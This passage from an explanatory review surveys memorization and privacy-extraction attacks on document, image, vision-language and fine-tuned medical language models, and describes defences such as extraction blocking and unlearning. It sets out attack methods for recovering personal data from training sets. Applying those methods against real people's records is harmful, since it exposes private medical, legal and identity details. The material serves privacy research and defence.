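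The contents of G also differed between the models. For Donut and Pix2Struct, G held page and table numbers and the names of organizations that recur throughout the collection. PaLI-3 could also supply the meaning of an acronym or a property of a chemical, which it had presumably learned from the web. It was also the best of the three at the ordinary task, scoring 87.6 out of 100 on new pages, against 76.6 for the best Pix2Struct and 67.5 for the best Donut. These scores use ANLS, which gives partial credit for answers with small spelling errors.

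Pinto and colleagues labelled by hand which canaries were personal data. Those the models memorized were mostly people's names, places such as travel destinations, and the serial numbers of tickets and products. Some occurred only once in the roughly 40,000 training samples. At their highest resolutions, Donut and Pix2Struct still returned such answers, but PaLI-3 did not.

### Why blurred pages make a model memorize

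Training rewards a model for producing the right answer, however it does so. If the text in a document is legible, learning to read lowers the model's error on every question. If the text is too blurred to read, the model can lower its error on that question only by linking the answer to the question and whatever else is visible. Low resolution in effect blanks out the answer during training, so the masked query is almost the same as the training input.

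*Unmasking the Secret Code* tests this explanation with newer models. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, to type made-up reference codes from screenshots, with the code visible in some runs and covered in others. They then hid the code and measured its exposure, a score in bits based on its rank among 20,000 candidates. When the code had been covered in training, the median code ranked first after four appearances. When it had been visible, the median exposure was 1.39 bits after 128 appearances, about what chance would give. The model trained on visible codes had learned to copy them from the screenshot, and when the researchers put a different code there, it typed the new one 91 percent of the time.

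The harder it was to work out the code from the screenshot, the more the model relied on memory. When the screenshot showed the code in binary, the model memorized more than with the plain code and less than with the covered one, up to 16 appearances. Reversing the order of the characters made little difference on its own, but also shifting each letter and digit four places along raised the median exposure to as much as 8.8 bits after four appearances.

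The researchers did not vary the resolution, so applying their result to Donut is an inference, but a natural one. The inference also agrees with the theory of the noise frames, because a model that cannot read the page makes large errors, and in that theory a record leaks more if the model would make a larger error without it.

### Fifty training runs

The set M comes from one pair of models, so an answer could land in it by chance. Pinto and colleagues ran their check with 50 training splits, 25 of which include any given canary, for Donut at its highest resolution and for the smaller Pix2Struct. From these runs they estimated the counterfactual score for masked queries, which they call the extractable memorization score. For canary i, if k_in of the 25 models trained with it return the answer and k_out of the other 25 do, the estimate is

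$$\hat{\mathcal{M}}_E(i) = \frac{k_{\mathrm{in}} - k_{\mathrm{out}}}{25}$$

If 20 models trained with the canary return the answer and one trained without it does, the score is 0.76. A second score, extractable simplicity, adds the two shares instead of subtracting them, which gives 0.84 here. It separates answers that every model returns (a score of 2) from answers that no model returns (a score of 0).

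Most canaries scored zero on both measures because hardly any model returned them. The answers in G had low memorization scores, as expected. The answers in E but not in G had memorization scores ranging from 0 to 1. For most of these, the two scores were nearly equal, so models trained without the canary almost never returned it. This supports the method that needs two models instead of 50, which takes much less computation. One Donut run at full resolution takes 64 graphics processors a whole day.

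The spread of scores also means that many memorized answers can be recovered after some training runs but not others. The 63 answers are therefore only what leaked from one model. A second model trained the same way on the same pages would probably expose a partly different set of people.

### Which part of the record acts as the key

In an extreme case, an attacker has the exact wording of the training question and the whole page except for one answer. Pinto and colleagues removed parts of this knowledge to find out which parts the attack depends on.

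The first test used pages with all text removed, leaving only the layout, pictures and logos. This is roughly what an attacker has when a form is available online. Donut's memorized answers fell from 63 to 26, and Pix2Struct's from about 94 to 27. Most of the personal data that the models still produced occurred more than six times in the training data, so the surrounding text seems to matter most for rare facts.

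The researchers then had a language model reword each question. For example, "What is the address shown in the document?" might become a question about the street name and city. The models returned far fewer of the hidden answers, but those from Donut and Pix2Struct still included names, ticket numbers and travel destinations that were unique in the training data.

Changes to the scan all reduced recovery less than rewording did. Pinto and colleagues made the page brighter or darker by up to a factor of two, rotated it by 5 or 10 degrees, or shifted it by 20 or 100 pixels. Rotation and shifting reduced recovery more than changes in brightness did, but an attacker can still use an imperfect copy of the document.

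The last two tests mismatched the question and the page. With the right question and the wrong page, Donut returned 4 answers and Pix2Struct 21, including a few names, dates and area codes that occurred only once or twice in training. With the right question and a plain black, white or grey image, the models returned no answers. With the right page and the wrong question, neither model returned an answer to any question it had trained on for that page.

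The question thus matters more than the page, but it is seldom enough without the right page. Asking the right question about the wrong page recovered only 6 percent as many answers as the full attack on Donut and 22 percent as many on Pix2Struct. One reason is probably that many questions are generic. Mathew and colleagues report that 71 percent of the questions in DocVQA are unique, and that the repeated ones mostly ask for things like a date, a title or a page number. Such a question fits thousands of pages, so the model needs the page to determine which answer to give.

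The counts from these tests include some answers outside the original 63 or 94, because changing the query can bring out new answers and also weakens the reference model, which can make M larger. PaLI-3's count rose when the text was missing or the question was reworded, but the extra answers were all general knowledge, not personal data.

A model that learns people's names from photographs can often recall them from written descriptions. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4b to name them from photographs. Given a written description instead, the model named the right person 62 to 68 percent of the time. A model trained on descriptions named only about 35 percent of the people from a photograph. Some of this success could come from correlation, because Wen and colleagues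 matched each name to the person's sex and ethnic background. An attacker who had the list of names and guessed from only those two facts would be right about 16 percent of the time.

### A fact repeated on many invoices

In many archives, the same private fact appears on many pages. Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, fine-tuned a model on invoices from thousands of companies. They then removed every trace of the issuing company's name from the image and text of other invoices and asked the model who had issued them. The model correctly answered 3.55 percent of questions about companies in its training data and 0.17 percent of questions about other companies. Before fine-tuning, it was never right. The model must therefore have linked names to something left on the invoice, such as its layout.

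Pinto and colleagues regard this as generalization, because the model applies what it learned from some documents to a new one. Leaving out a single invoice would change little if the model had trained on many others from the same company. But a company that wants to keep its business relationships secret would probably still object to the leak. If a record is everything the company contributed, the difference between 3.55 and 0.17 percent is memorization. Anyone who measures leakage from documents therefore has to decide whether a record is a single document or everything a company contributed.

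### Training the model to say the answer is missing

Pinto and colleagues compared four defences. Three change the question, which is the main part of the key, by rewording it when a user asks it or by adding a random six-digit string before or after it. The fourth, extraction blocking, changes the training data. For each question, it adds a copy of the page with the answer covered and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the correct response. The table shows how much each defence changed the score on new pages and how many memorized answers remained.

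| Model | Rewording | String before | String after | Extraction blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | −3.4 / 38 | −3.1 / 34 | −12.5 / 26 | +1.2 / 2 |
| Pix2Struct, smaller | −2.9 / 40 | −1.9 / 35 | −12.9 / 28 | +3.4 / 0 |
| Pix2Struct, larger | −2.6 / 37 | −2.0 / 33 | −13.8 / 25 | +2.1 / 0 |
| PaLI-3 | −3.7 / 4 | −3.2 / 3 | −8.1 / 9 | +1.5 / 0 |

Extraction blocking was the only defence that nearly eliminated the leak, and the only one that made the models more accurate. Both effects probably occur because the model trains on two versions of each page, identical except that one has the answer covered, and has to respond differently to them. A stored link between the question and the answer would produce the wrong response to the covered page, so the model does best by relying on what the page shows.

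The protection mostly carried over to queries unlike those used in training, such as reworded questions and rotated pages. Donut did worst, returning up to six memorized answers when the page was brighter than the original, one of them personal data. The larger Pix2Struct and PaLI-3 returned at most four, none of them personal data.

Pinto and colleagues warn that if the model replies that the answer is not present, an attacker may take this as a sign that the page was in the training data. They did not measure this effect. The reply would help the attacker only if the model gave it more readily for training pages than for other pages with an answer missing.

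Tito and colleagues used a model's answers to blanked-out invoices as one clue to whether a company was in the training data. Combined with other clues, the attack was right almost 67 percent of the time for companies with at least ten questions, compared with about half for guessing. *DocMIA* (Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2025) pools a model's responses to all the questions about one page to decide whether the page was in the training data. DocVQA has about four questions per page, so an attacker could pool refusals in the same way.

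Extraction blocking also has to be in place before training. For a model that already leaks, Xu and colleagues, who had measured pairs of fields leaking from identity documents, propose a form of unlearning. They give the model images without text, collect the pairs of private fields it outputs, and train it to stop producing them. They repeat this over several rounds, because a model that no longer gives out one pair may start to give out another. For each leaked pair a and b, training minimizes

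$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} = -K_a K_b$$

where K measures how far the model's predictions for a field have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original model. Multiplying the two makes the pressure on one field grow as the other moves, so training weakens both together. A second term keeps the model close to the frozen copy on ordinary documents. After this treatment, written prompts no longer extracted any pairs. Images still did, but at a rate 4.8 percentage points lower than with the best competing method.

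### Private details that were never the answer

The erased text on a DocVQA page was the answer the model had trained to give. But images often contain private details unrelated to the task, such as an email address in the corner of a screenshot. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) put random usernames and ID numbers on images used to fine-tune two models to answer ordinary questions about pictures. Being random, these details could not help with the task overall, but within a small training batch a detail can match the right answers by chance, and training may then store a trace of it.

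Ju and colleagues tested for such traces by training a simple classifier on the models' internal values to tell usernames used in fine-tuning from new ones. On one dataset, its accuracy rose from 85.5 percent before fine-tuning to more than 90 percent after. It also exceeded 90 percent when they asked about the ID number, which was no longer in the image. They take this as evidence that the model had linked each username to its ID, but the username was still in the image and there were only five usernames in each group, so the classifier could sort the images by username alone. When asked for the ID itself, the model never gave the right one.

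Wen and colleagues found a similar trace with a better control. They printed a random three-digit number on each photograph while training Gemma to name the person. They then compared the model's error on the naming task when the photograph carried the person's true number and when it carried another person's. After 100 epochs, the error distinguished the two cases with an AUC of about 0.7, so an attacker who can see the model's probabilities could test a number she already suspects. Asking the model for the number directly almost never worked. When they instead trained the model to state the number, it did so correctly for new photographs of every person.

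The risk is therefore much greater when the model is trained to output the private detail. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several models to describe 1,000 images containing invented personal data. They then gave each model a different form and asked it for another email address, phone number or social security number from its memory. When asked directly, Idefics2 revealed an email address 33 percent of the time, a phone number 27 percent and a social security number 15 percent. The prompts did not identify anyone, so these figures measure marginal memorization, and an attacker seeking a particular person's data would succeed less often.

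Chen and colleagues also told the models to refuse if privacy prevented an answer, and this strongly affected the results. LLaVA-1.5 refused 99 to 100 percent of the direct requests and leaked nothing, but a model that refuses may still have memorized the data. Xu and colleagues tested the same two base models, fine-tuned on identity documents, and found the opposite order, with LLaVA-1.5 leaking far more than Idefics2.

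## Naming the object in a photograph from its background

An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which other software can use to search or sort photographs. The document models were trained to give the answers they leaked, but the encoders that Meehan and colleagues studied were trained on photographs alone, without answers or labels. Even so, the embedding of a patch of background from a training photograph sometimes revealed the object next to it.

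These encoders are trained by self-supervised learning, which uses a task built from the pictures themselves instead of labels. In each training step, a program takes two random crops of the same photograph, perhaps flips or recolours them, and adjusts the encoder to make their embeddings more alike. Some methods also push the embeddings of different photographs apart. This mostly teaches the encoder general associations, such as the one between water and the birds often found on it. But when one crop shows only water and the other a black swan, the encoder can also match them by storing a link between that patch of water and that swan. Meehan and colleagues call this déjà vu memorization.

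### The test step by step

The hidden part x is the class of the object, and the known part y is a piece of the background. The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Meehan and colleagues trained two encoders in the same way, a target model on the photographs under test and a reference model on others. A third set of 500,000 labelled photographs, which neither model trained on, stands in for pictures that an attacker could find in public. They test each photograph as follows:

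1. They cut out the largest rectangle of background that does not touch the box marking the object. If it is smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, they skip the photograph.
2. They compute the target model's embedding of this rectangle.
3. They find the 100 public photographs with the nearest embeddings.
4. They take the most common class among these neighbours as the guess. The more the neighbours agree, the more confident the guess.
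5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the reference model.

They then swap the roles of the two models and average the results. For larger training sets, they also train both models on extra photographs, some of them shared, but never test on these.

Two photographs of dams illustrate the comparison between the target and reference models. In the first, the background rectangle includes some of the concrete structure around the dam, and both models retrieve pictures of dams. In the second, the rectangle contains only water. The reference model retrieves pictures of things often found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, while the target model still retrieves dams.

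Most of the experiments use VICReg, a popular self-supervised method. On the 1 percent of photographs where the target model's neighbours agreed most, its guesses were right nearly 95 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for a random guess. Some of those photographs are easy for any model, such as a basketball player with the ball cropped out, so memorization doesn't explain all of the 95 percent. But an attacker can still use the agreement among neighbours to tell which guesses to trust.

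### Four outcomes and the 10 percent

Each photograph falls into one of four groups, depending on which models name the object correctly.

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model right** | Correlated | Memorized |
| **Target model wrong** | Misrepresented | Unassociated |

After 1,000 epochs, more than 15 percent of the photographs were in the memorized group for VICReg, and under 5 percent were in the misrepresented group, where only the reference model is right. The reference model never trained on these photographs, so it must have been right by luck. The target model should be right by luck about equally often, so Meehan and colleagues subtract up to 5 points from the 15 and conclude that VICReg memorized at least 10 percent of its training set.

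This subtraction equals the difference between the two models' accuracies, because the correlated photographs count equally for both. Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographs, both models name the object in 150, the target model alone in 160 and the reference model alone in 50. The target model is then right 310 times and the reference model 200 times, a difference of 110, which is also 160 − 50. So the 10 percent is the usual gap between recovery with the record and without it. It applies only to photographs with a marked object and a large enough background, not to the whole training set.

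### Why the usual check misses it

Meehan and colleagues compare training runs using the déjà vu score. This is the target model's accuracy on the fifth of the photographs where it is most confident, minus the reference model's accuracy on the fifth where that model is most confident. They chose a fifth because VICReg's accuracy gap was about widest there, so the score is higher than the gap over all photographs. With 300,000 training photographs, the score rose from under 10 percent at 250 epochs to over 30 percent at 1,000, the number used in the original VICReg paper.

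Developers usually check such encoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of whole pictures, and compare its accuracy on the encoder's training pictures with its accuracy on new ones. The gap between the two changed by only a few points after epoch 250, while the déjà vu score tripled. This is probably because a whole picture shows the object. An encoder that recognizes swans well will do so in training photographs and new ones alike, whether or not it has also tied one particular swan to its patch of water, so the stored link can be detected only when the object is missing from the picture.

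More data barely helped either. The déjà vu score stayed roughly constant as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs, with 1,000 epochs each time, although the probe's gap shrank by more than half. This seems to conflict with the noise-frame theory, in which the limit on recovery falls as a model generalizes better.

The two can be reconciled because a different error limits memorization in each. In the noise-frame models, it was the error in classifying a full picture, which more data reduces. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, give a limit that suits the background test better. They count a photograph as memorized if the model's embedding leads to the right object where the best possible guess from population statistics would be wrong. The share of memorized photographs therefore can't exceed the error rate of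 that best guess, which is no higher than that of any real method of guessing objects from the backgrounds of new photographs. More photographs of lakes don't show what is floating on a particular lake, so this error stays large and the limit allows a lot of memorization.

The experiment also covers only a fivefold range of dataset sizes, and training used each photograph 1,000 times in every run. In tests on a wider range, memorization did fall as the dataset grew.

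### Loss settings, model size and the last layers

Déjà vu scores depend heavily on the training method. VICReg and Barlow Twins scored above 30 percent, while SimCLR scored 10 percent, even though linear probes on Barlow Twins and SimCLR were about equally accurate, at 54 percent. A classifier trained with labels had a déjà vu score of about 9 percent, and Byol, a self-supervised method, scored slightly lower.

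Memorization also depends on the settings within one method. VICReg has a weight that controls how strongly training pulls crops of the same photograph together. The recommended value of 25 is close to the worst for memorization, and raising it cut the memorization score sharply with little loss of accuracy. This is puzzling, since that part of the training links background to object. Meehan and colleagues do not claim to know why some settings memorize so much more than others. Larger networks also memorized more, as with T5 on the DROP questions.

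A developer can also remove the last layers. Self-supervised encoders consist of a large network, the backbone, followed by a few extra layers, the projector, which developers usually discard after training. Meehan and colleagues expected the projector to be the most overfitted part, since training acts directly on its output. VICReg's backbone showed almost no déjà vu memorization, but SimCLR's backbone memorized about as much as its projector and still retrieved dams from patches of water. Fine-tuning the whole model on a classification task lowered the score during the first few epochs, but the score then climbed almost back to its old level by epoch 20.

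### What an attacker would need

An attacker can run this test with black-box access and without the reference model, which isn't used to make the guess. But the model she attacks must return embeddings, preferably from the projector, and she needs a large set of labelled public photographs. In the test, these photographs came from ImageNet, as did the training data, so they matched that data better than any most attackers could find.

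The background crop is the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Meehan and colleagues concede that the exact pixels of a training photograph are harder to find than the opening words of a training text, and they did not try to measure the whole privacy risk. Someone who has the background usually has the rest of the picture too. A published photograph from which an editor has cut out a person might be an exception.

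An attacker would usually learn only the object's class, but sometimes more. For four photographs of badgers, the target model retrieved badgers of the right species, European or American, although ImageNet puts both in one class. For aircraft carriers, the retrieved pictures showed the ship from the right angle. Meehan and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the 40 most confident in each class, so the examples show what can leak but not how often.

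### From a caption to the objects it leaves out

A caption is much easier to obtain than a strip of background pixels. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) uses the caption as the known part of the record and the objects in the photograph as the hidden part. It tests CLIP, a type of model with one encoder for images and one for text. Training pulls the embeddings of a photograph and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. A typical caption mentions kitchen workers making dishes, while the photograph also shows a soda can, a ketchup bottle and a belt.

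The test embeds the caption, retrieves the public images with the nearest embeddings and uses an object detector to list the objects in them. Precision is the share of the listed objects that are in the training photograph, and recall is the share of the photograph's objects that are on the list. A reference model, trained on different image-caption pairs, shows how much of the result can be inferred from the caption alone.

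The overall score for a training set is the share of records on which the target model has higher precision minus the share on which the reference model does. With 10 million training pairs from the web, this margin was 9.1 points, and the equivalent margin for recall was 9.2. These margins do not measure how much better one model did on each record. For the ten most exposed records, the two models differed by more than 30 points in both precision and recall, so a small number of people could be at much greater risk than average.

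Here, the margins did shrink as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, though some records remained strongly memorized. Jayaraman and colleagues also tried four defences on the model trained on 10 million pairs. Hiding a random 30 percent of the words in each caption during training worked best. It cut the precision margin to 3.4 points and the recall margin to 3.8, but lowered the model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures from 25.2 to 24.1 percent. Stopping after 20 epochs instead of 200 reduced the leak but did not remove it, and it lowered accuracy.

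### Objections to the test

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, object that the caption test depends on a good object detector and on public images that resemble the training data. The test also ignores everything except the objects, including how they are arranged. Jayaraman and colleagues report that the detector often labels polar bears as jaguarundis, a kind of wild cat, but argue that such errors affect the target and reference models equally and cancel out. This argument works for consistent errors, but less well if the detector is worst on unusual pictures, which models tend to memorize.

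Wang and colleagues propose a score, CLIPMem, that needs neither a detector nor public images to search. For a photograph x, a caption y and a model h, let s_h(x, y) be the similarity of their embeddings. The alignment of the pair is

$$A_h(x,y) = s_h(x,y) - \text{average}\; s_h(x,y') - \text{average}\; s_h(x',y)$$

where x′ and y′ are photographs and captions from pairs outside the training data. CLIPMem is the alignment in a model trained with the pair minus the alignment in a model trained without it, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It measures how much more tightly training ties the two parts together, which is close in spirit to relational memorization. It is not a recovery rate, though, and a high score does not tell a patient what an attacker could find out.

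The score does help to identify which records a model memorizes. Wang and colleagues trained a model on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs they were testing. The pairs with wrong captions scored 0.586 on average and the others 0.440. Among the unaltered pairs, those with vague or mistaken captions scored highest. In one such caption, the writer said they could not see an image. These results agree with the earlier ones for randomly labelled records.

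Unlike hiding words, their defences also made the model more accurate. When they added a little random noise to the caption embeddings during training, the average score fell from 0.438 to 0.417 and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 63.1 to 65.3 percent. The fall in score is small, and comparisons between models are only rough because they rescale the scores using the highest and lowest in each dataset. Training on 7 million different pairs, each used once, still gave a score of 0.425, so repetition is not the main cause of what CLIPMem measures.

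Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compares the déjà vu test with a score based on the similarity between embeddings of altered copies of a picture. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, have much higher déjà vu scores than other self-supervised models but lower scores on the other measure. The paper suggests that hiding most of a picture during training creates a strong correlation between background and object, which the déjà vu test exploits.

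However, the reference model should already cancel such a correlation. Another possible explanation is that a masked autoencoder is trained on masked queries, as Donut in effect was with blurred documents.

### A test without a second model

All these tests require training at least two models, which rules them out for most large published models. Training CLIP once on 40 million pairs took about ten days on 32 graphics processors. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replace the reference model with a method that uses less compute to estimate how well anyone could guess the object from the background.

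One version is an ordinary image classifier trained to name the object from background crops of other photographs. Another uses a detector to list the things visible in the crop. It starts with how common each class is, then multiplies by how much more often each listed thing appears in that class's backgrounds than in backgrounds generally. A stove, for instance, makes "microwave" much more likely. The version for CLIP uses a separate text model to find public captions similar to the training caption, and its guesses are the objects in the pictures paired with those captions.

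On average, the tests that need less compute give similar results to those that need more. For CLIP trained on 40 million pairs, the precision margin was 7 points with the text model and 6 with a full reference model, and the recall margin was 6 points with both. For VICReg and Barlow Twins, the image classifier also gave scores similar to those from a second encoder.

The reference methods agreed less on individual photographs. Any two of them agreed on only about 40 percent of the photographs whose objects could be guessed by correlation, even when the encoders were trained on the same data with different methods. A photograph in the "memorized" group with one reference model may therefore be in the "correlated" group with another, although the estimated share of memorized photographs is fairly stable. Pinto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their 50 training runs on documents.

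The lower-compute test let Kokhlikyan and colleagues measure published encoders for the first time. VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO memorized less when trained on all of ImageNet than when trained on 300,000 of its photographs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to better generalization from more data. Meehan and colleagues had found roughly constant scores between 100,000 and 500,000 photographs, but the published models may also differ in other training details. A published CLIP model trained on 15 million pairs still showed memorization, with margins of 7 points for both precision and recall. The lower-compute tests may slightly overstate memorization, because they count correlations that a simple classifier misses as memorization.

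### Filling in half of a photograph

An encoder can only help an attacker find similar pictures, but a diffusion model can draw the missing part. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and had a diffusion model fill in each one 5,000 times. Most completions are plausible but not faithful to the original, so the attacker needs a way to pick out the faithful ones. The researchers divided the model's loss on each completion, a measure of how badly the picture fits what the model learned, by the loss of a second model that had not trained on the photograph. They kept the ten completions with the lowest ratios, meaning those that fit the attacked model unusually well. These were substantially closer to the original when the photograph was in the training data. For one picture of a bird with the central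 60 percent hidden, the ratio helped to find accurate completions only if the bird was in the training data, so the success came from memorization. The attacker must be able to read the model's loss and have a comparable second model, so black-box access to finished pictures is not enough.

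## Inferring one fact about a person from others in a fine-tuned language model

Comparing the attacked model with a second model helped to identify faithful completions of half-hidden photographs. Rosenblatt and colleagues similarly compare language models, some fine-tuned on private medical or legal text, to decide whether a fact the attacker suspects about someone is in that person's record.

They also tried the older kind of attack, which needs an exact prefix, on their own medical model. They gave the model a whole conversation between a doctor and a patient plus the first 10 words of the written summary, and 42 percent of the next 50 tokens the model produced appeared in the true continuation. But an outsider who had all that would already know most of what she could steal, and she is more likely to have a few facts from a social media post.

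### The threat model

Rosenblatt and colleagues call their version partial-information fragment inference. A fragment is a word or short phrase, such as "osteoarthritis". Let s be a person's record in the fine-tuning data D. The known part y is a small set of fragments from s, and the hidden part x is a candidate fragment the attacker wants to check. She writes a prompt about a patient whose medical summary contains the fragments in y, and reads off the model's probability that the summary also includes x. If the model splits x into several tokens, she multiplies their probabilities.

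She does this with three kinds of model:

- p_D is the probability of x under the attacked model, which trained on D.
- p_D′ is the probability under a reference model, fine-tuned on similar data D′ that lacks s.
- p_world is the average probability under a few general models that trained on neither dataset.

An attack is a rule that turns these three numbers into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that x is in the record. She is right only if the record was in D and contains x. If Jane Doe's note was never in D, a high score can only reflect what the model learned about people like Jane.

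### The likelihood ratio attack

The simpler of the two attacks ignores the outside models and uses the ratio

$$\ell = \frac{p_D}{p_{D'}}$$

The attack draws on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. According to the lemma, the best test for deciding between two explanations at a fixed rate of false alarms compares how probable the evidence is under each. Ideally, the evidence would be the whole trained model, and the explanations would be training with the record and training without it. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for a large language model, so the attack uses the ratio for one fragment instead.

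Rosenblatt and colleagues worry about a false positive in which the attacker concludes that Jane smokes because she has osteoarthritis and people with osteoarthritis in the data often smoke. The ratio gives some protection against this. If the reference model learned the same link from its own patients, p_D′ is also high and the link cancels out. As with any reference model, the protection weakens if the reference data come from a different source, such as a town with fewer smokers than the clinic's.

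### Deriving PRISM

Their second attack, PRISM, is meant to reduce such errors by adding p_world. Let M be the event that the person's record was in the training data, and m its probability. The overall probability of x given y is a weighted average of the two cases:

$$P(x \mid y) = m\,P(x \mid y, M) + (1-m)\,P(x \mid y, \text{not } M)$$

The attacker wants P(x | y, M). Rosenblatt and colleagues solve for it, then replace P(x | y) with p_world and P(x | y, not M) with p_D′:

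$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{world}} - (1-m)\,p_{D'}}{m}$$

To estimate m, they start from a prior belief β that the record was in the data and update it using the ratio ℓ. Bayes' rule requires the probability of seeing that ratio with the record and without it. These are unknown, so they use ℓ for the first and 1/ℓ for the second, which gives

$$m = \frac{\beta\,\ell}{\beta\,\ell + (1-\beta)/\ell} = \frac{\beta\,\ell^2}{\beta\,\ell^2 + 1 - \beta}$$

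Suppose that, given Jane's known conditions, the fine-tuned model gives "smoker" a probability of 0.06 and the reference model gives it 0.02. The ratio is 3, and with β = 0.5, m is 4.5/5 = 0.9. The table compares two possible outside opinions.

| Outside models' probability of "smoker" | Likelihood ratio | PRISM score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.053 |

The likelihood ratio attack treats the two cases alike, but the PRISM score is 16 times higher in the second, where smoking is a reasonable guess for anyone with Jane's conditions. A safeguard against the Jane Doe error should score the second case lower than the first. The PRISM score can also be written as p_D′ + (p_world − p_D′)/m, so whenever p_world is above p_D′, stronger evidence from the fine-tuned model lowers the score. In the second case, for example, the score would have been 0.08 if the fine-tuned model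 had given "smoker" the same 0.02 as the reference model.

The problem probably comes from replacing P(x | y) with p_world. The derivation needs an average over models trained with the record and models trained without it, but all the outside models were trained without it.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also tested PRISM on a toy model in which they could calculate every probability. This trigram model predicts each letter from the two before it by counting, so if "ab" occurs ten times and "abb" three times, the probability of b after "ab" is 0.3. They used alphabets of four to seven letters and sequences of four or five letters. PRISM had a higher AUC than the likelihood ratio in almost every setting, by a wider margin when the attacker knew more letters. But the "world" model in this test was fitted to D and D′ together, so it had processed the target records and was close to the average that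 the derivation requires. These results are therefore weak evidence that PRISM works with outside models that have never processed the record.

### Results on medical and legal text

The medical data are 1,700 conversations between doctors and patients, with summaries. A program that recognizes names of diseases and drugs extracted the fragments. Rosenblatt and colleagues dropped conversations that contained no fragments, which left 948 records for training, 69 for validation and 312 for testing. The legal data are court cases on sentencing and criminal possession, split the same way into 748, 188 and 235 records, with fragments such as "burglary" or "12 years in prison".

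A classifier serves as a comparison for the two attacks. It receives the same three probabilities but also learns from labelled examples of right and wrong candidates. A real attacker would not have such labels, so the classifier mainly shows how much information the probabilities contain. The table gives the share of true facts in the medical data that each attack flagged when it also flagged 2 or 5 percent of the wrong candidates. Random guessing would also flag 2 or 5 percent of the true facts.

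| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, 2% / 5% | Qwen-2-7B, 2% / 5% | Mistral-7B, 2% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with labels | 6.3 / 14.9 | 8.2 / 16.3 | 5.5 / 12.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.3 / 10.6 | 9.5 / 16.2 | 2.9 / 8.8 |
| PRISM | 4.4 / 11.5 | 4.3 / 11.0 | 4.2 / 11.3 |

The attacks typically did two to four times as well as guessing but still missed more than 80 percent of the true facts. They were weaker on the legal data, where the AUC for Qwen was 0.61 for the likelihood ratio, 0.59 for the classifier and 0.55 for PRISM. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that legal terms are already common in pretraining text, so fine-tuning leaves a fainter trace.

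Larger models leaked more than smaller ones. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, leaked slightly less than full fine-tuning.

### How much of this is memorization

An attack that detects memorization should improve as the model trains longer on the same records. The likelihood ratio attack on the Llama model did, with its AUC rising from 0.54 after one epoch to 0.64 at convergence, around epoch ten. PRISM's AUC barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67. The ratio contained almost no information after one epoch, so PRISM must have got most of its accuracy from what is plausible in general. Replacing the outside models with DeepSeek's much larger V3 and R1 raised PRISM's AUC on the converged model from 0.67 to 0.70, which is consistent with this. To that extent PRISM is a form of imputation, which is the same objection Jayaraman and Evans raised about tables.

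Rosenblatt and colleagues replaced some of the known facts with wrong ones, but did not directly test how the number of known facts affects the attacks on language models. With 75 percent of the known facts false, the AUC on the one-epoch model fell from 0.68 to 0.65 for PRISM and from 0.66 to 0.61 for the classifier, and stayed at 0.54 for the likelihood ratio. They take this as a sign that the attack is robust, which they attribute to the model having learned links between individual pairs of fragments. This robustness would help an attacker with poor information, but it also means that the score hardly depends on whose facts are in the prompt, which would be surprising if the attack were recovering a particular patient's record.

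Tonekaboni and colleagues use this kind of change to check for the Jane Doe problem. They alter a personal detail in the prompt, here the patient's age, and query the model again. If a small change makes the sensitive diagnosis disappear, they suspect memorization. For one patient with hepatitis C and another with alcohol abuse, the model made the same prediction at similar ages, which points to a general pattern. The check needs no reference model.

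The likelihood ratio attack worked best on rare terms. Of the 1,034 different fragments in the medical test, 47 percent occurred only once. The attack found 17.5 percent of the true facts on these fragments at a 2 percent false-positive rate, compared with 2.5 percent on the more common ones. PRISM did better on common fragments (AUC 0.73) than on rare ones (AUC 0.57).

The figure for rare terms may overstate how well the attack links conditions to patients, because the wrong candidates came from notes outside the fine-tuning data. A rare term such as "brachial plexopathy" can have a high ratio just because the attacked model trained on a note containing it and the reference model did not. That would be marginal memorization, which reveals that somebody in the data has the condition but not who. A stricter test would pair each patient's known facts with rare conditions from other patients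 in the same data. If the ratio stayed high for those pairs, the attack could not tell Jane from the other patients.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also attacked a smaller Llama model fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 3. At a 2 percent false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio found only 0.9 percent of the true facts, fewer than guessing would. The classifier found 4.4 percent and PRISM found 4.0 percent. The simplest explanation is that the noise removed most of what the ratio detects but left the general correlations that the other two attacks use.

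### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs probabilities from the attacked model, but Rosenblatt and colleagues concede that the most powerful closed models offer limited access to them or none. For the same reason, she can't use those models for p_world. A clinic that runs an open model on its own server may expose the probabilities, but it could turn that option off.

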